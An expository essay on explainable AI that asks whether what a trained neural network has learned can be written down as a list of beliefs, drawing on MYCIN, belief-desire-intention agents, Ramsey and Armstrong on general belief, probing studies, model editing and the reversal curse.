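# Writing down what a trained neural network has learned as a list of beliefs

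## Why explaining a trained network calls for a list of what it has learned

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them using examples. Programmers write the code that arranges and adjusts the numbers, but they don't choose the values. These networks recognise images, translate, write software and answer questions in ordinary language. People affected by their outputs often want to know the reasons for them, and the field of explainable AI tries to supply those reasons.

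One proposal starts from the way people use beliefs to explain each other's actions. For example, a man took his umbrella because he believed it would rain. If a trained network has learned regularities from its data, perhaps those regularities can explain its behavior in the same way, and someone could write them out as a table of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". Whatever the designers built in would go on a separate list. Philosophers disagree about when a machine's state counts as a belief. As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what the system does.

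### What training leaves behind

Suppose someone wants to predict whether a colleague, Ann, is in her office from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is Friday, whether it is afternoon, and whether Ann's bicycle is in the rack. A very small network can do this with three input units and one output unit. A unit is a place in the network that takes a numerical value, and its value for a particular input is its activation. Each input unit has activation 1 for yes and 0 for no. The output unit multiplies each of these activations by a number called a weight, adds the products to a constant, and converts the total *z* to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The user reads the result as the probability that Ann is in.

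Before training, the weights are useless. If they all start at zero, the output is always 0.5. The training program works through a log of past visits. For each visit it computes the output, subtracts it from what happened (1 if Ann was in, 0 if she was out), and multiplies the difference by a small step size. It then changes each weight by that amount times the matching input. Say the first visit fell on a Friday afternoon with an empty rack, and Ann was out. The difference is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the Friday weight, the afternoon weight and the constant each drop by 0.05, while the bicycle weight doesn't change because its input was 0. After many passes through the log the numbers settle, perhaps at these values: constant 2.9, Friday −2.1, afternoon −1.8, bicycle 2.2.

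On a Friday afternoon with an empty rack, the total is now −1.0 and the output 0.27, so the network predicts that Ann is out. With the bicycle in the rack, the total rises to 1.2 and the output to 0.77, so it predicts that she is in. It would make this prediction even if the log held no Friday afternoon with a bicycle in the rack, because the bicycle went with Ann being in on other days. This is generalisation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define as using regularities and structure in the training data to solve a task on data the model has not seen. They argue that people who want a network explained want to know how it generalises.

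This network has learned that Ann is in except on Friday afternoons when her bicycle is gone, though that sentence appears nowhere in the program. Anyone can confirm that it has learned this by working through the eight possible inputs, but most networks have many more. *Interpretability in ML*, an online overview, lists some weights from a classifier for handwritten digits that is hardly more complicated than Ann's network, with one weight for each pixel of the image. The overview says that these weights, such as −0.0383 and −0.0811, are hard to interpret by themselves. Most networks also have layers of units between input and output, so that many of their weights connect one unnamed quantity to another and do not correspond to a pixel.

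The code that defines a network doesn't help explain what the trained network has learned, because it is too short to contain that knowledge. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines can define a network able to learn object recognition, while the knowledge about objects it gains in training is stored in millions of weights. The paper rightly concludes that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that creates it than through the properties that result, but explaining why the network called a particular picture a wolf requires understanding those properties.

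### A program that could print its reasons

This difficulty is specific to learned systems, and older AI programs often didn't have it. Expert systems, for example, draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. The best-known early one is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's explanations worked.

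At one point in a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor can type WHY. The program then prints its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and the facts it has already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Below these it prints the rule it is trying to apply, RULE037. Under this rule, if the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again brings up the rule for which the program needs the category, and typing HOW shows the grounds for any established fact. For the gram stain, the only ground is the doctor's answer to question 11.

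MYCIN's programmers did not have to discover anything about the program to have it explain its actions. Experts had supplied the rules, and the programmers had built them from 60 basic components, each with a template for turning it into English. The program also recorded which rules had succeeded and which had failed. Scott and colleagues wrote that, as long as the rules adequately show why the program acted, an explanation "can simply entail printing each rule or its free-text translation".

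An engineer could do the equivalent for Ann's network by printing the four numbers and the sum. Such a printout would be complete and exact, but for a network with millions of weights it would be useless to nearly everyone. The obvious remedy is a set of readable rules like the ones MYCIN had from the start, except that someone has to recover them after the network is trained.

### Beliefs, desires and valuings

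The recovered rules should take the form of beliefs mainly because people already explain deliberate action that way. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson define reasons as the contents of the mental states, chiefly beliefs and desires, in light of which someone formed an intention to act. Their pattern for a reason explanation has two premises, a desire and a belief, from which the intention follows. For example, a woman wanted to get in better shape and believed that running leads to better shape, so she intended to run. Without the belief, the desire doesn't explain why she chose running over rowing.

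A reason in this sense differs from a mere cause because it can figure in the agent's own deliberation. Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* gives the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. One might explain this by saying that she thinks he broke the window, or that she is a tyrant. Both could be true, but only the thought about the window could have figured in her deliberation, since nobody reasons "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son". Besides beliefs and desires, Knobe and Malle count valuings as reasons, meaning likes and dislikes directed at an action or its outcome, such as a fondness for snow.

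Some programmers have built agents (programs that choose actions) in the same way. A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, stores explicit beliefs about its surroundings and explicit goals, and it selects among plans that its designers wrote. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, adds valuings, which are preferences among options, to such agents and gives an algorithm that produces explanations from them. Its running example is Jo, a visiting academic who needs coffee. The kitchen machine makes a free coffee-like substance but requires a staff card. Ann has good coffee pods in her office, but they are available only when she is there. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee, which Jo would need money to buy.

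The designers lay the options out as a tree, with the goal at the top, the options below it and single actions at the bottom. To explain an action, the algorithm collects the conditions that had to hold for the action to be possible. Where the agent had to choose among options, the algorithm adds the condition that made the chosen option available, the conditions that ruled out others, and the preference that decided between the rest. If Ann is away and Jo goes to the shop, the explanation is "I had money, Ann was not in her office, and I prefer shop coffee to kitchen coffee."

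People seem to like explanations of this sort. In a first survey, with 109 participants, Winikoff and colleagues found that explanations combining valuings with beliefs, and explanations comparing the options concretely, ranked above the alternatives. In a second survey, the presence of valuings was most strongly associated with a high ranking. Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* adds evidence that explanations citing a single factor are too short. These rankings, though, measure which explanations people prefer to hear. The truth of the explanations was not in doubt, because the designers had written every belief condition and preference that the algorithm reported.

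### The same errand with one learned belief

A small change to the coffee example removes that guarantee. Suppose a robot runs the errand for Jo, and its designers rank Ann's pods first, the shop second and the kitchen last. In the original program, "Ann is in her office" is a condition that the agent either believes or does not. Suppose we replace that condition with the small network from above, which estimates whether Ann is in before the robot sets off. It is three o'clock on a Friday, the bicycle rack is empty, and the robot heads for the shop. A full explanation of that action has four parts.

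| Ingredient | Content | Where the designers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Jo has coffee | Top of the goal tree |
| Valuing | Pods before shop, shop before kitchen | Ranking in the code |
| Built-in belief | Pods are available only when Ann is in | Condition attached to the plan |
| Learned belief | Ann is out on Friday afternoons when her bicycle is gone | Nowhere as a sentence; four trained numbers produce it |

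A BDI explanation algorithm would report that Ann was not in her office and stop there. The robot based this on a network's output of 0.27, not on an observation. Jo might reasonably ask how the robot could tell, as MYCIN's users could with HOW, but the program has no rule to show for the network's output. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) answers questions of the form "why X rather than Y?" for BDI agents by reconstructing the decision from the agent's plans and a trace of what it did. This method would have the same gap, since the Friday rule is in neither the plans nor the trace.

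If Ann sells her bicycle, the robot will walk past her open door every Friday afternoon and spend Jo's money at the shop. Someone who had read the learned belief could predict this, but the designers could not if they had read only their own code.

A belief can also be built into a network's layout rather than written as text. *Wittgenstein and ML parameters vs architecture* describes a case where one network's layout guarantees a proposition that another network has to learn. Still, the designers chose the layout, and they can work out what it guarantees without looking at any trained weights.

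### One decision, or everything the network would apply

Jo's question concerned a single trip. Much of explainable AI has likewise tried to explain single decisions, with mixed results. In AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Hase, an interpretability researcher, recalls the excitement over methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification. For example, a highlighted background would suggest that the network had labelled a dog a husky because of the snow. Hase says the methods later fell out of favor because they mostly did not prove useful in studies with human users, and theoretical work showed that some popular ones can do no better than chance in certain settings.

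Even a correct highlight would explain only one photograph. It wouldn't show whether snow counts towards "husky" in every picture, or only when the dog is small or no other animal is in view. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes a higher-stakes case, in which a network that classified X-rays relied, among other things, on a large letter "R" that marked the right-hand side of the image. Finding that the letter influenced one classification would give a hospital reason to distrust the network. To know how far to distrust it, the hospital needs the general rule, including what the network does with images that lack the letter.

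A doctor could ask MYCIN about a particular case, such as how it knew that this organism was *E. coli*, or about its general method, such as how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In answer to the general question, MYCIN showed the five relevant rules and a summary of the evidence they tend to use. Scott and colleagues expected most questions to be about particular consultations, and for some purposes answers to those may be enough. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in the everyday vocabulary of reasons will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided it tracks the system's behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, by contrast, argue that explaining AI systems piece by piece fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and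 that safety requires knowing this. The two positions are compatible, because a loan applicant wants the grounds for one refusal, while whoever has to approve the system wants to know how it will treat future applicants.

The most ambitious version of the second project is "thought logging", which the philosopher David Chalmers proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its beliefs, goals, probabilities and similar attitudes over time. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from lasting ones that are mostly idle, which it would encode in its weights. The output of 0.27 on Friday at three is an active attitude, and the rule about Fridays and bicycles is a lasting one.

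Chalmers notes that a full log may be impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so the list would never end. One of his suggestions is to log only the active attitudes. That would keep the list finite, but it would also omit the learned generalisations, which the X-ray case calls for. His other suggestions, to log the most significant attitudes or to search for those that meet some criterion, suit a rule table better, but they require somebody to decide which rules to include.

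### The claim to be tested

The coffee robot example suggests a bold claim, that listing the learned beliefs is the hard part of explaining an AI system. The reasoning is that the designers can copy out the goals and built-in beliefs, and an algorithm already exists for assembling beliefs, goals and valuings into an explanation, so only the learned beliefs are missing. Chalmers makes a similar claim about thought logging, which records goals and probabilities as well as beliefs. He calls it a central challenge and highly nontrivial, and says the field has no broad and reliable techniques for it yet, but he does not single out learned beliefs as the difficult part.

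The coffee robot makes the claim look stronger than it is, because its designers wrote down its goal. Where training has shaped a system's goals as well as its beliefs, the source code will not reveal the goals either, and a list of beliefs would leave them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that an explanation should match a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. The sentence about Ann's Fridays gives the right yes-or-no answer in all eight cases, but the network adds up four numbers and does not test for an exception on Friday afternoons. If a good explanation has to include that addition, even a perfect list of beliefs would be incomplete.

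## When a learned generalisation counts as a belief

Ann's network predicts that she is out on Friday afternoons when her bicycle is gone, but it contains no sentence stating this. Whether the network can believe it depends on what a general belief is. "Ann is out today" is about one occasion, while the sentence about Fridays covers every Friday afternoon, including future ones. The twentieth-century philosophers F. P. Ramsey and D. M. Armstrong both held that believing something general consists in how a person goes on to judge particular cases.

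### General beliefs as habits of judging

In *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript of 1929, Ramsey argued against his own earlier theory of laws of nature and took laws to be rules that people use in judging: "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G", where F and G stand for kinds of thing. This differs from picturing a general belief as a sentence stored in the mind, "all F are G". Teichmann (2014), in *Ryle on hypotheticals*, explains that for Ramsey, stating such a rule amounts to expressing a psychological habit. Two people with opposite habits can still disagree, because events may prove one of them right.

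The online essay *Popperians Bayesians and Ramseyians* uses swans as an example. Someone who regards all swans as white has a rule, which on this view is neither true nor false and has no probability. When the person is about to meet a swan, the rule produces the belief that this swan will be white. That belief can be true or false, and a black swan falsifies it. After enough failures, the person stops applying the rule.

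Armstrong's view is close to this. His *Conclusion* (2009) to *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (first published in 1973) describes beliefs about particular facts as structures in the mind that map reality. General beliefs are dispositions to extend the map according to general rules, in exactly the sense that brittleness is a disposition of glass. A brittle glass would break if someone struck it, and a person with the general belief about Ann would add "Ann is out" to the map on noticing an empty rack on a Friday afternoon. If "Ann is out" is already on the map, the general belief can make the belief that the rack is empty help keep it there.

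Both accounts fit a trained network better than the idea of a belief as a stored sentence does. A stored sentence has no effect until something applies it. MYCIN needed a program to look up its rules, whereas Ann's network computes a prediction directly from the facts about the day. Training also resembles the swan story, since each wrong prediction changes the weights a little. The resemblance ends when the engineers freeze the weights and send the robot out, because counterexamples it meets after that don't change the weights.

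The fit is imperfect. Ramsey called belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer", but according to another essay, *The Next Swan*, he distinguished beliefs that people hold in words or images from mere habits of response, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has found harmful. Ann's network has no words, and its Friday rule looks rather like the animal's habit. Armstrong's comparison also shows that a disposition alone is not enough for belief, because glass has dispositions but no beliefs. A system can extend a map only if it already has one, in the sense of having states that represent particular facts and guide what it does.

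### The objection that no belief has weights of its own

People commonly think that beliefs cause behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who learns that astronomers may demote Pluto and doesn't think about it for days. When he reads in his son's textbook that the solar system has nine planets, he says that there is some dispute about that. It seems natural to say that this belief, out of the thousands Kai has, caused the remark.

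William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that certain neural networks contain nothing that could play this role. (William Ramsey is not the author of the 1929 manuscript.) In their view, everyday psychology assumes that a belief has content, that a person can gain or lose it more or less by itself, and that it can cause an action while other beliefs play no part. For example, Alice may believe that she can answer her e-mail at the office and that she can meet her research assistant there. Either belief would be reason enough to go, but we still think it makes sense to say that she went this time because of the e-mail.

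They then trained a small network with 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. The input was a coded sentence such as "dogs have fur", and the output had to be near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. The network learned 16 sentences, all stored in the same set of weights. A second network learned the same 16 and one more, that fish have eggs. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, in no pattern that matched the extra sentence. If beliefs were separate items, one might expect the second network to look like the first with something added. The three philosophers concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence caused an answer. They also concluded that if human memory works like this, nobody has beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology describes.

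We can reproduce this difficulty with Ann's network. Suppose we add a visit to the log, on a Friday morning with an empty rack, when Ann was out. The network had given a probability of 0.69 that she was in. One update on this visit, with a step size of 0.1, lowers the constant from 2.90 to 2.83 and the Friday weight from −2.10 to −2.17. The network has no weight just for Friday mornings, so the correction also changes its output for unrelated visits. For a Tuesday afternoon with an empty rack, for example, the output falls from 0.75 to 0.74.

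Different weights can also produce the same predictions. Doubling all four original numbers doesn't change the network's yes-or-no answer for any of the eight possible inputs. Two networks can therefore share the Friday rule with no weights in common. Ramsey, Stich and Garon also made this point, and doubted that all the networks we might describe as believing that dogs have fur would share any property that a science of networks could use.

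### Three replies

This argument is much weaker on a dispositional account of belief, because a disposition need not be a separate part of the thing that has it. A glass has no part that is its brittleness. "Dogs have fur" is also a general sentence, the sort that Armstrong's account explains by a disposition rather than a stored item, so he would not have expected a search to find 16 separate items. But the 1990 network had no exposure to dogs. It learned to label coded sentences as true or false, which falls some way short of a disposition to attribute fur to each new dog. It is also hard to see how a dispositional account can distinguish Alice's going for the e-mail from her going for the assistant, when both dispositions would take her to the same place.

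Another reply attributes beliefs to the whole system instead of matching them to its parts. Zerilli argues for explaining automated decisions in terms of reasons, drawing on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Such an explanation can leave out how the weights produce the behaviour, just as people explain each other's actions while knowing almost nothing about neurons. The drawback is that this sets a low bar for belief. On some versions, even a thermostat has beliefs, because one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it.

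Chalmers accepts something like this consequence. He proposes "generalized" attitudes, which cover a thermostat's representation of the temperature and don't require a mind. He grants that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its beliefs, but argues that an account of beliefs can be easier for people to follow, can give reasons, and can capture generalisations that a step-by-step account misses. This is a sensible defence of talking about beliefs, but it justifies each attribution only if it is useful. Somebody has to check that "the network believes Ann is out on Fridays" predicts more than a list of the network's past outputs would.

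The last reply, an empirical one, is that a toy network with four middle units may be a poor guide to a large one. Researchers have since extracted logical belief bases from the weights of some small networks, and in large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, some facts seem to have a rough location. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues on the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer brought the answer back. When they trained that layer to produce "Rome" instead, the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument gives no reason to expect such a neat edit, though the evidence on how neat these edits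 really are is less favourable.

### Looking for a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state inside a language model should meet, to a fair degree, before anyone treats it as belief-like. They focus on internal states because they distrust behaviour as a guide to what a model believes. An economist can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect all of its activations. They usually do this with a probe, a separate small model that receives the activations without the text and predicts whether the language model takes a sentence to be true.

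Accuracy requires what the probe reads off to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. If true beliefs don't help to explain why the model performs well, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. But a probe can be accurate without tracking truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any usable set of test sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. Earlier tests by Herrmann and Levinstein showed that probes Azaria and Mitchell had trained for accuracy alone were not tracking truth. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. On a set of common facts, adding sentences with "not" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negated sentences.

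To be coherent, a method for reading a network's beliefs must give opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, give the same verdict when a sentence is reworded, and also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A researcher can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent system should be sure that it is one or the other. Coherence alone is too weak, though, because a method that tracks what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, can also be fairly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probing method that Burns and colleagues built around coherence and found it fragile.

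Uniformity means that the same way of reading off truth works for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein say they require it partly for convenience, because without it nobody could use a probe on subjects where the right answer is unknown. The evidence they cite is mildly discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space separating true from false could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities.

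The final condition, use, is that the model relies on the state in producing its output. A researcher can test this by changing the state and checking how the output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend a newspaper instead, then it was using that representation. Such tests are hard to interpret because true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, and nobody knows in enough detail what a language model is doing overall.

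Chalmers says that most philosophical theories of how mental states get their content appeal to the information a state carries, the use a system makes of it, or both. A probe by itself measures only the information. He gives an example with evidence of both, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. Their probes could tell from the network's activations which colour of piece was on a given square. When the researchers changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

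By the four conditions, Ann's network has beliefs only in a limited sense, at best. Its predictions are accurate enough, and the robot acts on them. But nobody can give it the combined claim that Ann is in and the shop is shut, so it can't show coherence across combinations of claims. Uniformity across subjects hardly applies, because the network covers only one.

Probes read activations, so they can show that a model treats a sentence as true at a given moment. This is an example of what Chalmers calls an active attitude. A lasting attitude is visible only in a pattern across many active ones, and anyone compiling a rule table would still have to find that pattern.

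### Changing one belief and watching the others

Before these conditions appeared, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues had tested models for belief in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They fine-tuned models of about 100 million weights to judge factual claims or answer questions, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. Those models are tiny by present standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests remain instructive.

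A model gave the same answer to two versions of a question 69.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions, and 25.8 per cent of the time on another set, about people. Logical consistency depended on the direction of the inference. When a model correctly accepted a claim, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, it was right about a claim that followed, such as that a viper has a brain, 85.6 per cent of the time. When it rejected the second claim, it also rejected the first, as logic requires, only 16.5 per cent of the time.

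Ramsey's rule makes sense of this lopsided result. A habit of regarding every vertebrate as having a brain applies when one meets a vertebrate, but not when one meets a creature without a brain. We would expect a person who believed the general proposition to infer also that a creature without a brain is not a vertebrate, so these models had something closer to the habit than to the belief.

Hase and colleagues also edited the models' weights to change single answers. On true-or-false claims, the edits nearly always worked, and the model's answers to claims that followed from the new one were right about three-quarters of the time. But the edits often changed answers that should have stayed the same. After an edit to which award a person had received, for example, the model's answer about where she had studied stayed the same in only 41 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the editing method.

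The researchers then changed each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other answers changed. They drew the result as a "belief graph" with 1.88 million links, and could see no reason for most of the links they inspected. One claim in twenty, when changed, altered more than 390 others. This looks like the leak in Ann's network on a larger scale, and it gives Ramsey, Stich and Garon some support. The editing tools may have caused part of the damage, though, and correct answers were more stable than wrong ones. On one dataset, about 96 per cent of correct answers survived an edit to another claim, compared with 75 per cent of wrong ones. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent". Later researchers have used fine-tuning to plant beliefs in far larger models and tested how deeply the models absorbed them.

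### One number behind sixteen answers

Large recent models are much more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from a philosophical view close to the intentional stance, which says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming it has them predicts its actions well enough. They leave open whether this view is right and test whether one number, representing a model's degree of belief, can predict how the model will respond to quite different requests.

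Smolin and Wilder ran nine models on three tasks, with 500 cases of each. In one task, the model read a patient's profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man with no reported hypertension or diabetes, and received 16 separate prompts about the patient. In response to three of them, it estimated how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. In response to the other 13, it made decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet that the patient had the disease. The other two tasks were to identify a werewolf in transcripts of a party game and to predict the results of social science experiments.

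They assume that for each case the model has a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no prompt *j*, the probability of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(*z*), with β_j greater than 0

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and α_j and β_j are constants fitted for each prompt. Because β_j is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely, and the model switches from no to yes at a single value of *z*. The restriction is essential because, with no limits on the formula, a single number could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

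For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and they accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible formula hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a new task or a new type of decision without refitting. These models' stated probabilities alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

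Some decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if he doesn't is worth taking when the probability of disease is above one third. The same threshold applies to screening if the instructions say to screen at 33.3 per cent, or that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording, and these models often bet only at higher confidence. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder show in this comparison.

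Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model's behaviour alone, partly because bets mean nothing to it. That doubt now looks too strong for the best current models on these tasks, because their answers about bets agreed with their other answers even though they couldn't collect any winnings. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept every figure and still deny that the results show belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon hold that a belief must be a separable cause, and the study gives anyone who agrees with them no reason to change their mind, because it didn't examine the inside of the models. It does meet most of Zerilli's requirements for belief.

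The study is less helpful to someone who wants a list of learned generalisations. *z* is the model's judgement about one patient. What the model has learned about kidney disease is how *z* depends on age, blood pressure and other factors, and the study does not report that. The weights alone don't determine *z* either. In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model answer the same case several times, reasoning before it gave a probability. About half the variation in its answers to a case came from differences in that reasoning. A list drawn from the weights would therefore have to describe a tendency, since the model's judgement each time depends partly on the reasoning it writes first.

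### Facts that hold in one direction

Even a model that answers consistently about patients may store a fact in a way that no believer would. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models failed to name Hawthorne when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In a test with real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

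If Hawthorne is the composer, then the composer is Hawthorne, whereas all F being G does not imply that all G are F. If a person sincerely affirmed one of the statements about Hawthorne but was unsure of the other, we would wonder what they had understood. Chalmers reports the same one-sidedness in edited models. After researchers edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it outputs that the tower is in Rome, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

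The figures for GPT-4 are three years old and may not hold for current systems. Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training leaves in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, likewise found that models generally handled such inferences more flexibly from a prompt than after fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse facts that belonged to a larger structure of knowledge, and that adding worked-out inferences to the training data improved the results.

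If a model works like a table of rules, each entry in the list has to state the direction of the rule. "If the question names Hawthorne, answer that he composed *Abyssal Melodies*" describes such a model correctly. "The model believes that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" would lead a reader to expect the model to name Hawthorne when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, which it can't do.

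## Separating what was built in from what was learned

Fine-tuning put the fact about Uriah Hawthorne into the models' weights, so it belongs on the list of learned beliefs. Other regularities in a network's behaviour are built in by its designers, and the behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a regularity was built in or learned. Suppose a network judges from photographs of two children whether they are siblings. If Jack is Jill's sibling, then Jill is Jack's, so the network should give the same answer whichever photograph comes first. It can learn this from examples, or its designers can build it so that the order of the photographs can't affect the answer.

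### The same belief in two places

Each photograph reaches the network as a list of numbers. The network multiplies every number from the first photograph by every number from the second, weights each product by an entry in a square table called a matrix, and adds the results to a constant. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two lists, *A* is the matrix and *b* is the constant, then

score = *v*₁ᵀ*A* *v*₂ + *b*

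The function from Ann's network then turns the score into a probability.

With two numbers per photograph, *A* has four entries. Training might leave a weight of 0.9 on the product of the first photograph's first number and the second photograph's second number, and 0.8 on the product of the first photograph's second number and the second photograph's first. Suppose Jack's photograph is (1, 0), Jill's is (0, 1), and the constant is 0. Only one product is then nonzero, and its weight is 0.9 when Jack's photograph comes first and 0.8 when Jill's does. The network therefore gives a probability of 0.71 that Jack is Jill's sibling and 0.69 that Jill is Jack's, so it has learned the symmetry of siblinghood only approximately.

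The designers can instead use a layout that only allows symmetric matrices. The program stores the entries on and above the diagonal and builds the full matrix by adding this half to its mirror image. The two off-diagonal entries are then always equal. If training sets them to 0.85, the score for these photographs is 0.85 in either order. Different data would have produced a different number, but the score would still have been the same in both orders.

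A free matrix can also end up with 0.85 in both places, for example if training starts from zero and every update uses each pair of photographs in both orders. If the other entries match too, the two networks give identical outputs for every possible pair, so someone testing only their behaviour would conclude that both believe siblinghood is symmetric. But training could have given the free matrix asymmetric weights, whereas the other network's layout allows only symmetric ones.

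Wittgenstein wrote in *On Certainty* that our doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, like the hinges on which a door turns. Symmetry is such a hinge for the second network, because no photograph can count against it. Someone who noticed that a free matrix was nearly symmetric could also make symmetry a hinge, by averaging 0.9 and 0.8 and rebuilding the network with the symmetric layout.

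### Why the difference matters

If the owner retrains both networks to judge whether the first child is the second child's *older* sibling, the right answer changes when the photographs are swapped. The free matrix can learn this by giving its two 0.85 entries different values. The symmetric network has to give the same probability in both orders, so for siblings of different ages it can do no better than a probability of 0.5. Somebody has to change the code to fix this, because more examples won't help.

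The distinction also helps people find the source of an error. If Ann starts leaving her pods in the kitchen, the coffee robot will go wrong because of a condition that its designers wrote. If she sells her bicycle, the robot will go wrong because the log of visits is out of date. The designers may be responsible for both errors, since they probably also chose the log, but each would need a different fix.

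Methods for finding learned beliefs may also detect something that the architecture supplied or that was already present in the input. The obvious check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. If the result hardly changes, training can't explain it.

### What methods find without training

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied this check to probes that gave each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent right on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent on its second. The same kind of probe got 96.3 per cent right when Hewitt and Liang instead passed ELMo's representations of single words through untrained layers. The high scores on the trained layers are therefore weak evidence that ELMo learned much grammar from reading words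 in context.

This is probably because many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its label. To measure this memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe has to memorise the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

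| Activations | Accuracy of linear probe (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The probe was barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on untrained layers, but the second layer's higher selectivity suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words and more on something training had added. On a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, accuracy alone showed a clear benefit from training. It rose from 79.9 per cent with untrained layers to 89.7 per cent with ELMo's first layer.

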